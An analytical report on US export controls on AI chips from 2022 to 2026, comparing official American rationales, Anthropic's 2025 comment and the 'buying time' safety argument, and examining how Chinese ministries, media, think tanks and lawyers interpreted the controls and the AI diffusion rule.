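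Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quoted a more specific aim from the rule itself, which BIS expected to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Advocates of buying time want the same effect. Johnson also thought the rule reflected growing concern about AI's use in hacking and the design of biological weapons, but the reasons BIS gave in its announcement were circumvention and national security in general.

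An order that President Trump signed on 29 September made "super intelligence" the government's new name for AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). BIS's use of the term in November therefore does not signal a new concern about runaway AI.

### The reasons side by side

The table compares the official reasons with the buying-time argument, and with a comment that Anthropic sent to the Commerce Department in April 2025.

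| | Official reasons, 2022 to 2026 | Buying-time argument | Anthropic's comment, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Chinese military power, surveillance, new weapons, cyberattacks, loss of American leadership | AI that its developers cannot control | China gaining a decisive advantage; biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Who poses it? | The Chinese state; in the diffusion rule, malicious actors generally | Any developer of very powerful AI, including American ones | China, and people who misuse AI |
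| What is the remedy? | Deny China the best chips, while selling American technology elsewhere and, since 2025, some chips to China | Increase the lead, then slow down and work on alignment | Deny China chips, stop smuggling, and build data centres in America |
| When should the controls end? | No end point given | In principle, when alignment is solved or a reliable agreement makes the controls unnecessary | No end point given |

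The reason for the controls matters a good deal to China because it affects when they might end. Someone who supports them only to gain time for alignment research has a reason to lift them once that research is done, but a government that wants to stay ahead in technology does not, because there will always be a next generation of chips.

### What Anthropic told the Commerce Department

Two weeks before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to winning the strategic competition with China and to reducing chip smuggling. The company expected powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wrote that the first nation to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It urged the government to keep the rule in force while making any changes.

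Anthropic argued that the earlier controls had worked, citing figures from Epoch AI, a research group, on the computation developers used for training. Chinese developers had been on course to match American ones until late 2021. Since then, training computation had grown about fivefold a year for American developers and about threefold for Chinese ones. Epoch considered some of its estimates for individual Chinese models speculative.

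At those growth rates, the lead would grow by between five and six months each year. If two countries start level, and one multiplies its training compute by 5 each year and the other by 3, the leader is ahead by a factor of 5/3 after a year. The follower, growing threefold a year, then needs another ln(5/3) / ln 3 ≈ 0.46 years to reach the level the leader has already reached. Anthropic used the figures to argue that the controls were keeping America ahead, though it could also have used them to argue that the controls were gaining time for alignment research.

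Much of the comment is about industry. Anthropic feared that companies would build their data centres abroad, and compared the danger to the decline of American chip manufacturing and China's dominance in solar panels and batteries. The rule also let buyers in many countries order up to about 1,700 H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without a government review. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and wanted tighter limits on these smaller orders. It also asked for more money for BIS to enforce the rules.

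Safety appears in a short passage on misuse. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps in making a biological weapon than earlier models, but still made several critical errors. The company warned that such abilities would grow over the next two to four years and that the United States had to keep them out of the wrong hands. It did not mention AI escaping human control or the need for time to prevent that. The word "alignment" occurs only in a closing phrase about developing the technology "in alignment with American values and interests".

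We can infer little from the omission about what Anthropic's staff believed, since a company writing to a government department will choose arguments that officials are likely to accept. But Anthropic gave officials reasons much like their own, rather than a safety argument that they then ignored. In the spring of 2025, a Chinese reader who compared the comment with the government's statements would have seen little difference between the best-known safety-minded developer and the government.

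### How much the difference matters

The law partly explains the government's silence about alignment. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it holds its powers for national security and foreign policy reasons, so an official who privately feared runaway AI would still have to justify a rule in those terms. That would not have been difficult, because Biden's 2023 order had already treated evasion of human control as a serious security risk. But the administration did not use the order's language about this risk when it explained the diffusion rule.

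BIS's silence about alignment is weak evidence of what individual officials believed, but fairly strong evidence of what the government was prepared to defend in public. Because BIS never gave alignment as its reason for restricting chips, it can hardly have used alignment as a pretext, as the Chinese charge implies. The charge makes more sense when applied to the "national security" rationale, or to private advocates who talk about safety and also stand to gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

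Export controls can also serve an aim that officials never stated. If a chip shortage slows Chinese AI training, it does so whether officials were thinking about missiles or misaligned AI. A safety advocate can therefore reasonably support the November 2026 rule for its effect on training, whatever BIS's reasons for writing it.

The government's reasons affect what it does next, and it is not bound by the advocates' reasons. Under the H200 rule, for example, if sellers shipped China the most allowed, American buyers would have twice as many H200s as Chinese buyers. If that were the only difference in training compute, the simple model of a compute lead would put the United States only four to eight months ahead. American companies can also buy newer chips that China cannot, so the real lead should be longer. But BIS did not have to consider whether the lead would be long enough for alignment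 research, because it had never promised to protect time for that.

Diplomacy can also outweigh the controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) covered a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. Trump was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026.

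## How did China respond to the controls of 2022 to 2024?

China's ministries protested within days of each round of controls. They accused the United States of abusing the idea of national security to hold back Chinese technology, and demanded that it lift the restrictions. They did not discuss whether denying China chips might make AI safer. American officials had not justified the controls on those grounds, so the two governments argued about national security, trade rules and China's right to develop.

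### The first official answers

BIS published its first rule on 7 October 2022. The next day Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said the United States was acting "to maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" because it needed to keep its "sci-tech hegemony", according to the Associated Press's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022).

On Monday MOFCOM also spoke of technological hegemony, as Liu (2022) reported in *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*. But in the same statement it welcomed, as a sign that cooperation could work, BIS's recent removal of nine Chinese organisations from its Unverified List, which imposes extra procedures on American exporters. MOFCOM objected to BIS's addition of 31 others. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* found the overall reaction surprisingly muted, partly because the Communist Party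 was holding its five-yearly congress. The China Semiconductor Industry Association (2022) also objected to the rule, but asked Washington to return to the industry's existing international forums and seek agreement there.

BIS tightened the controls on 17 October 2023. MOFCOM replied the next day in a statement that appeared in several English versions. Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023) quotes the ministry as accusing the United States of "abusing the national security concept", while Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023) uses "overstretching". The ministry also complained of unilateral bullying and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests, which it had not done in the 2022 statement as Liu reported it.

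BIS announced the third round of controls on 2 December 2024, and MOFCOM responded the same day. A spokesperson said that the United States "talks one way and acts another" (Global Times, *US talks one way and acts another*, 2024). Xi Jinping had made nearly the same complaint to President Biden in Lima 16 days earlier. MOFCOM now called the controls economic coercion, and on 3 December China restricted exports of several minerals to the United States.

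Four Chinese industry associations also advised companies that day to reconsider buying American chips, which they called "no longer secure". By "secure" (*anquan*) they probably meant partly that supply was reliable, since they were reacting to a decision to cut it off. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the statements, considers them a guide to the leadership's concerns, because the party controls all such associations. A reporter then asked the Ministry of Commerce how to tell whether an American chip was secure. The spokesperson, He Yadong, repeated the usual charges without answering (*Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (December 5, 2024)*).

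### What the standard charges mean

Chinese officials most often accuse the United States of "overstretching national security". Mao Ning made this charge a week after the first rule (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*), and officials repeated it in both later rounds. They don't deny that a country may restrict trade for security reasons. In Lima, Xi told Biden that all countries need to protect their national security but should not overstretch the concept, "still less use it as a pretext for malicious moves" to contain others (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima*, 2024).

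Xi was accusing American officials of either defining security too broadly or invoking it insincerely. The first accusation is easier to support. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that Chinese organisations use AI overwhelmingly for civilian purposes, and that nobody weighed the costs and benefits of the 2022 controls. Triolo works for a firm that advises companies, many of which would like to sell more to China, but he is not alone in thinking the controls too broad. The second accusation is harder to reconcile with the evidence that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory obtained restricted chips through smugglers and cloud services. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* attributes this evidence to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. BIS did not invent the military risk, though one laboratory's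 case can't justify every restriction on civilian companies.

China's charge of "long-arm jurisdiction", that American rules bind companies in third countries, is accurate. Neither government disputes this, but they disagree about whether the United States is entitled to impose such rules. Before December 2024, a manufacturer that could not send a chipmaking machine to China from an American factory could often send the same machine from a factory abroad. BIS then required licences for many foreign-made machines that depended on American technology, and CSIS noted that a single American chip could bring equipment under the rule. Japan and the Netherlands already had similar controls. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, partners such as South Korea and Singapore would face licensing unless they adopted equivalent controls. MOFCOM called the rule interference in trade between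 China and third countries.

The charge about supply chains is that restrictions hurt everyone, American companies included, because chipmaking is so international. State media cite a Boston Consulting Group estimate that US chip companies could lose 37 percent of their revenue and 18 percent of the global market. But that estimate is for a complete ban on selling chips to Chinese customers, which none of the three rounds imposed. A better source is a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, quoted by Triolo, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies that make the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected some disruption from the start, and said its 2022 rule included a temporary licence to limit the short-term effect on supply chains.

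The charge of containment is about American intentions towards China as a whole. In March 2023 Xi publicly accused the United States of leading a Western policy of containment. According to Fortune (2023), Shi Yinhong, an international relations scholar at Renmin University, told reporters that the leadership had long held this view. He said Beijing saw the growing lists of restricted Chinese companies as hostile, along with arms sales to Taiwan and criticism over Ukraine. In Lima, Xi named China's right to development as one of four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge.

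Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the chip limits were not meant to impair China's economic growth and that the vast majority of semiconductors would remain unrestricted, according to the Associated Press' *China protests Biden’s ‘improper’ new chip controls* (2023). The second statement is correct. Yet in December 2024 the Commerce Department wanted to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The US was therefore openly trying to hold back an industry that Chinese leaders consider essential to growth. Whether that amounts to containing the country depends on how much one thinks China's future relies on advanced chips, and both governments seem to think it relies on them a great deal.

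### Did the small yard grow?

Chinese officials and media soon used Jake Sullivan's phrase "small yard, high fence" to criticise US policy. The Chinese version, 小院高墙, literally means "small courtyard, high wall". Xie Feng, then a vice foreign minister, used it in a speech criticising decoupling and the US Chips Act, as Cyril Ip reported in the *South China Morning Post*. By 2024 it was a standard term of criticism in Chinese diplomacy.

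The fullest official argument that the "yard" of restricted technologies was growing came in September 2023, after Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. *Building "small yard, high fence" will eventually backfire on U.S* (2023), published in People's Daily under the pen name Zhong Sheng, recalled American promises that everything outside the yard would stay open to China. It said that in practice the measures "have continued to expand in scope and tighten in severity". It counted more than 1,300 Chinese companies, institutions and individuals on American sanctions lists, and concluded that the real aim was to block China's technological progress.

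Xi Weijian, an associate professor of Marxism at the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology, made a somewhat different argument in a Chinese-language opinion piece whose title calls the policy futile and short-sighted (席伟健, *美打造“小院高墙”是注定徒劳的政治短视行为*). He compared the policy to acupuncture and minimally invasive surgery. In his view, Washington had refined its earlier attempt at decoupling by choosing technologies that matter for security, in which America leads and Chinese institutions lack basic knowledge. On this reading, the policy's narrow scope is no comfort to China, because the United States has chosen the places where restrictions hurt most.

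The record of the three rounds supports what *People's Daily* said about the direction of change. Many of the additions concern the Entity List, a list of parties that American exporters generally can't supply without a licence. The table lists tools and factories by "node", a label in nanometres (nm) for a generation of chipmaking. A smaller number means a newer process.

| Round | Chips | Chipmaking | Companies | Countries |
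|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Powerful AI chips with fast links | Tools for processors at 16/14 nm or below and for advanced memory; limits on help from Americans | 31 join the Unverified List | China |
| October 2023 | Nvidia's A800 and H800, and some less powerful chips | More tools, including some older lithography machines, which print circuit patterns | 13 join the Entity List | 43 more countries |
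| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, from the type called HBM2E upwards | More tools, including many made outside the US | 140 join the Entity List, 136 of them Chinese | Equipment makers in countries without matching controls |

The country figure for 2023 comes from CSIS, and the company figure from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the change to lithography. According to Li (2024), in *The United States has added more than 130 Chinese companies*, MOFCOM counted 136 new listings in 2024 because it included only Chinese entities, while the American total of 140 included companies in Japan, Singapore and elsewhere. BIS had also added quantum technology to its export controls in September 2024, and TMTPost's *China Blasts US Move to Tighten Export Controls on Quantum and Semiconductor* reported that the Foreign Ministry protested again.

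The scope of the controls grew in every respect, mostly after *People's Daily* published its commentary. The figure of 1,300 is weaker evidence of this growth because it covers many lists and many reasons for listing, and most of those names had nothing to do with the AI chip rules.

A fixed threshold can also cover more of the market as ordinary chips improve, without any new rule. A TPP of 4,800 is about 30 percent of the H100's TPP, but only about 13 percent of the roughly 36,000 TPP of Nvidia's B200, announced in March 2024. Triolo makes a similar complaint about factories. BIS treated 16/14 nm processors as advanced in 2022, when the leading manufacturers were already making chips at 7 and 5 nm.

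### The American reply

American officials said they were closing gaps. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2023 changes were meant to "modify and reinforce" the first rule. The links of Nvidia's A800 and H800 ran at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, below the 2022 limit, but the chips kept most of their usefulness for AI. According to CSIS, Raimondo later warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable Chinese AI, she would control it "the very next day".

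The rules on chipmaking also had gaps. Huawei's 2023 phone contained a 7 nm processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC had made it without the newest lithography machines by dividing a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. CSIS also describes two SMIC factories, one making advanced chips and the other older ones, joined by a bridge with an automated track that could carry silicon wafers between them. Equipment sold to the unrestricted factory could therefore serve the restricted one. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

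A Reuters reporter put the American argument to Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning the day before the 2023 rules appeared. She replied that the United States should stop "politicizing and weaponizing trade and tech issues", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 16, 2023*. She did not say whether a government with a legitimate restriction may stop companies from getting around it. The Chinese government considers the original restriction illegitimate, so for Beijing the question is largely moot.

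The American reply explains the controls on the A800, the H800 and the connected factories well, but it explains the memory controls less well. Companies that sold high-bandwidth memory to China before December 2024 were not evading a limit on memory, because BIS had not set one. CSIS thinks BIS had underestimated how much memory matters to AI. Beijing saw the memory controls as a new restriction, although Washington saw them as closing a gap in its policy.

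Both descriptions are fair, because the United States was trying to deny China a capability, not just specific products. Whenever Chinese companies found another way to get that capability, officials had a reason to restrict that too. The controls could be narrow at any given time, but the policy didn't limit how far they could expand.

### The complaint to the World Trade Organization

On 12 December 2022 China asked the United States for consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first formal step in a trade dispute. It relied partly on two rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I requires members to treat one another equally favourably, and Article XI forbids most export restrictions other than taxes and duties. In January 2024 the Foreign Ministry was still calling the controls discriminatory and a breach of the equal-treatment rule, according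 to Xinhua's *US export control slammed to curb China's chip industry* (2024).

The controls single China out, and the US hardly disputes it. The US defended them as a matter of national security, which it says the WTO is not the place to discuss. Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations. The US reads "which it considers" as leaving the decision to each country.

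WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether the circumstances described in the article existed. Three days before China filed its complaint, other panels rejected the United States' argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. China therefore had a serious legal argument, though the United States could have pointed to the military uses of chips, which are easier to show than those of most imported steel.

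The argument was unlikely to produce a binding result. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses a case can appeal and prevent the ruling from becoming binding. China had not obtained a ruling on the chip controls by the end of 2024.

A defence based on AI safety would probably have had to rely on a different part of the agreement, Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health unless a country applies them in a way that discriminates arbitrarily. The United States would have had to explain why chips were too dangerous for Chinese developers when American developers could buy as many as they could afford. Advocates of buying time could answer that the leader would use its lead for safety work, but the US government had not committed to that.

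China also took its case to the United Nations. On 3 December 2024, the day after the third round of controls, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology. China's Foreign Ministry welcomed it as a sign of growing opposition to "small yards with high fences" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2024*). The resolution does not bind the United States.

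### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for managing AI internationally. He did so in Beijing at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. BIS had published its second round of controls the day before, and Global Times pointed out the contrast. The timing was probably a coincidence, since China had scheduled the forum well in advance. But the first controls were already a year old, and the initiative's text is clearly directed at such measures.

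China's Global AI Governance Initiative gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States or mention chips. China also circulated the initiative as a document of the United Nations, where many countries without an advanced chip industry might welcome a promise of equal access.

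The same text also addresses safety, calling for AI systems to be tested according to their level of risk and kept under human control. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* noted the similarity to British and American proposals on testing and risk management, but argued that Beijing was also using the initiative to protect its access to AI and its sovereignty. A government can have both motives, worrying about dangerous AI while wanting its own companies to have the best chips.

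Chinese officials continued to treat AI safety and export controls as separate subjects. In Lima, Xi and Biden agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems and to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, places Xi's complaint about the "small yard" under trade and technology. When Xi spoke of a pretext, he meant national security, not fear of runaway AI.

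Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closer to linking AI safety with the export controls in March 2024. He said AI must always remain under human control, and that trying to build a "small yard, high fence" in AI would be a mistake with historic consequences, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Wang treated safety and equal access as parts of the same programme. Western advocates of chip controls think equal access may endanger safety, and Chinese officials did not address that argument in their replies to the three rounds of controls.

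## How did Chinese readers interpret the AI diffusion rule?

China's ministries read the diffusion rule of January 2025 as a US attempt to rank the world's countries and keep developing ones behind. The rule did rank countries, and BIS said it wanted most of them to stay short of the most advanced models. But the ministries did not mention that the rule also offered companies in those countries many more chips if they met strict security conditions. Chinese journalists, lawyers and government researchers described the rule more fully. When the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, Chinese analysts saw a change of method. The Chinese government was angry about a warning against Huawei's AI chips that BIS issued the same day.

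### Three groups of countries

Earlier chip controls covered China and a limited number of other countries. The diffusion rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some destinations. It divided countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The rule treated buyers according to both their own location and where their ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

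| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence needed if the buyer certifies that it will follow limits on resale and remote use |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | BIS normally grants licences up to a national cap, then refuses them |
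| Barred | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | BIS normally refuses licences, as before |

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the cap for each country in the middle group at 790,000,000 TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP for each H100, the cap allows:

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives almost the same figure, 49,901. Every country had the same cap, so India could import no more than Switzerland. A government could get its cap doubled by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The cap counted computing power, so it would allow fewer of the newer chips, only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s by CSIS's calculation.

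Each buyer outside the barred group could order up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national cap. BIS considered such quantities far too small to train a leading model.

A company could also get around the national cap by becoming a "validated end user", a status BIS would grant after checking the company's security. With one approval, a company from the first group could build data centres almost anywhere outside the barred countries. But it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power within the first group, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

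A company from the middle group needed a separate approval for each country. Its limit in each country rose every quarter until it reached 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the ordinary cap for a whole country. BIS set the limits to keep these data centres about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

CSIS counted 19 security requirements for companies from the first group, including secure transport, staff vetting, records of installed chips and limits on how fast anyone could extract data about a model. Companies from the middle group also had to show that they were reducing their dependence on Chinese suppliers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), they had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example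 through mass surveillance.

### The control on model weights

The rule created a category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS reasoned that anyone who stole a model's weights could copy them instantly and more easily remove the developer's safeguards. BIS would normally refuse licences to send the weights outside the first group. Companies from that group could receive them without a licence, even at sites in most other countries, if they took specified security measures.

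Engineers estimate the computation used in training with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are chiefly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

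6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

These are the figures for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which would need about 2.6 times as much computation to reach the threshold. Carnegie wrote in January 2025 that no existing model had reached it, and CSIS put GPT-4 and its leading competitors of that time at around 10^25 operations.

A country could still reach 10^26 operations under the national cap. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at its peak. If 49,900 of them worked together at 40 percent of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 59 days. But a country's chips would arrive over three years and go to many buyers, and the leading developers would meanwhile move on to larger models.

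BIS exempted open-weight models. It knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for now the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. Developers could adapt an open model without a licence if the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

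The control also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It didn't restrict people who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights. CSIS thought the exemption for open weights would encourage countries in the middle group to publish their models, which might help China, already a major contributor of open models through companies such as DeepSeek.

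### What the ministries said

MOFCOM responded on 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration released the rule. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), the ministry said the rule tightened controls on chips and "model parameters", extended long-arm jurisdiction and obstructed other countries' normal trade with China. It again accused the US of overstretching national security and promised to take necessary measures. The ministry did not discuss why BIS might want to control a model's weights.

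MOFCOM also relied heavily on American critics. It said US technology companies and industry groups had called the rule hasty and excessive, and that the Biden administration had ignored them. US companies had indeed criticized the rule, in some cases because they feared Chinese competition. Oracle executive Ken Glueck warned, in a passage *Global Times* quoted, that the rule would probably hand most of the world's AI and graphics chip market to Chinese companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American officials told critics there was no evidence that China could soon export large numbers of AI chips.

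The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun put more emphasis on inequality between countries. Global Times' *AI is humanity’s common asset* (2025) quoted him as saying that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy". He said the United States was dividing the world into tiers, giving access to countries it considered "close" and barring "the rest", and that its real purpose was to deny developing countries, including China, the right to make scientific progress.

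Guo also promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its work at the United Nations to help other countries develop AI. Xinhua's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025) reported that he promised an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI. That message would appeal to governments in the middle group, many of which had just learned that Washington would limit their chip imports.

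In their reported remarks, neither ministry addressed the dangers BIS had described, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, or mentioned that a company in the middle group could get more chips by improving its security.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms commentator, told *Global Times* that Washington was gathering its allies into a "small circle" to contain China. Ma also said that Chinese operators and some computing centres used almost entirely domestic chips and no longer depended on American ones. This is doubtful, since lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun wrote eight months later that Chinese companies still depended on American chips and computing power to some extent.

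### What Chinese officials and companies read

*Caixin*, a Chinese business magazine, gave more of the American reasoning. *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (Du, 2025) stressed that the licence requirement broke with tradition by applying worldwide. It also reported BIS's argument that exporting advanced models anywhere, even to an American ally, makes China or another country of concern more likely to get them. The headline singled out the limits on training models overseas, which affected Chinese companies using data centres abroad. A machine-generated summary that *Caixin* published with the article covers the exemption for open models and BIS's reason for it.

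CCID, the think tank under China's industry ministry, circulated a 26-page abridged translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), to the ministry's leaders and departments, local industry authorities and trade associations. It is dated 19 May, six days after BIS announced the rule's withdrawal, but doesn't mention the withdrawal. In a note, the translator writes that the rule aims to strengthen American control over advanced chips and models, and to create an ecosystem that the United States and its allies can trust. The translator does not accuse Washington of containment.

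The translation includes the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) warnings about weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, the limits for validated companies, and the aim of keeping those companies about a year behind. It leaves out the two passages closest to the concerns of AI safety advocates. In one, BIS quoted a 2024 memorandum in which President Biden said that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. In the other, BIS said that spreading AI in stages would, among other benefits, give time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters of chips spread around the world.

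CCID may have had no particular reason for these cuts, since it shortened the whole document and even left out the national cap of 790,000,000 TPP, the figure that mattered most to many countries. But a Chinese official who relied on the translation would not have known that BIS had mentioned time for safety work.

Another distinction was lost because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both security and safety. BIS wrote that buyers who met "robust security and safety standards" could get large quantities of chips. CCID translated this as 严格安全标准, or strict *anquan* standards. The translation is natural and correct, but a reader could not tell from it that the original named two things.

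Chinese lawyers treated the control on model weights as a practical problem for their clients. In September 2025, after the rule's withdrawal, 段, 蒋 and colleagues (2025) advised companies in *AI 管制前沿*, a Han Kun article on American chip policy, that the rule was still a useful guide to what might replace it. They explained the 10^26 threshold and noted that BIS had planned to refuse most licences to send the weights of models above it to companies headquartered in China. They expected cloud providers to face stricter duties to check who was training large models on their chips.

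*AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a later Han Kun guide for AI companies expanding abroad, describes the weight control as part of a US shift from controlling particular goods to watching model training, rented computing power and supply chains. The guide appeared in April 2026, two months before the order on two Anthropic models. According to Mayer Brown, that order covered even access to the models, which the diffusion rule had left unrestricted.

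Neither Han Kun article discusses whether training compute is a good measure of a model's danger. BIS called it a reasonable proxy and said better measures might become available. A developer with better methods could build a model below the threshold that was as dangerous as one above it, and BIS would not have controlled its weights.

### Was the rule about hierarchy?

BIS gave two criteria for the first group. A country's government had to have taken measures to stop the diversion of advanced technology, and local conditions had to encourage companies to use AI in ways that advanced the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. The second criterion resembles what Guo said about access for "close" countries.

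But political closeness to the United States was not enough to put a country in the top group. Almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle group, including Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy. CSIS suggested that Washington also wanted partners with export controls and enforcement like its own. Guo's reference to a game for rich countries is also only partly right, because Israel, Singapore and Switzerland are rich but faced caps. He was wrong to say that the United States barred "the rest", since most countries could buy chips up to a limit. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia would have had easier access than before, because they had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip.

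A company from the middle group that met the security conditions could get far more chips than the ordinary cap allowed for its whole country. BIS would have had little reason to allow this if it had wanted only to keep those countries weak.

Yet even if such a company met the conditions, it would still have been about a generation behind an American one, however well it protected its chips. BIS could answer that every large data centre abroad adds some risk of theft, even one run by a trusted company in an allied country. This is a fair reason to limit how much computing power goes abroad, but a weaker one for setting different limits according to a company's nationality.

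American officials also had aims beyond security. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance control of technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other countries. In an earlier example of that leverage, the Emirati technology company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment before it could get Nvidia chips, according to Carnegie's January article. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that chips were a reward for cutting ties with China.

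The passage on "safety mitigations" makes it harder to read the rule as serving only hierarchy or only security. If new models are dangerous until developers understand them, keeping most countries a generation behind is a safety measure. This is the closest BIS came, in explaining a chip rule, to the argument that controls buy time. BIS presented the extra time as a benefit of the rule, but the limits for validated companies would have risen every quarter on a fixed timetable, whether or not anyone had used that time to develop the mitigations.

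Guo's claim about developing countries is the hardest to judge. BIS said countries in the middle group would be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", conceding that it wanted to keep them from the most advanced work. Most of them had no plans for frontier work, and their people could still use American models online, so Carnegie expected the rule to have a limited effect on most countries. Malaysia, however, would have lost a great deal. CSIS cited projections that its data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, growth that the cap would have made difficult. Chinese companies were among the main customers, and CSIS expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there. The limits would have hurt a developing country's industry while also restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips through Malaysian data centres.

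The Chinese ministries were right that the rule created a hierarchy and that Washington wanted to be at the top of it. They offered no evidence that the rule's real purpose was to hold back developing countries, and the terms for validated companies count against that claim.

### The withdrawal as a change of method

The Trump administration announced the withdrawal of the rule on 13 May 2025. A research team at the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations (2025), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, wrote that American containment of Chinese AI had officially entered a "Trump 2.0 era".

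CICIR attributed the withdrawal to problems the rule caused for Washington. The Trump administration and companies such as Nvidia accepted that the rule might keep some AI technology from reaching China, but thought it would burden American companies, damage relations with allies and push other countries towards China. CICIR thought the government still had the same aim after dropping the rule.

The team summed up the new policy as 开源 and 截流, which an English translation gives as "open source" and "diversion". Here 开源 means opening a spring, not open-source software, and 截流 means cutting off a stream. The pair plays on a familiar Chinese phrase about increasing income and cutting expenses. The United States would spread American AI technology widely and cut off the flow of Chinese AI to the rest of the world. CICIR thought the result would be a global AI ecosystem without China.

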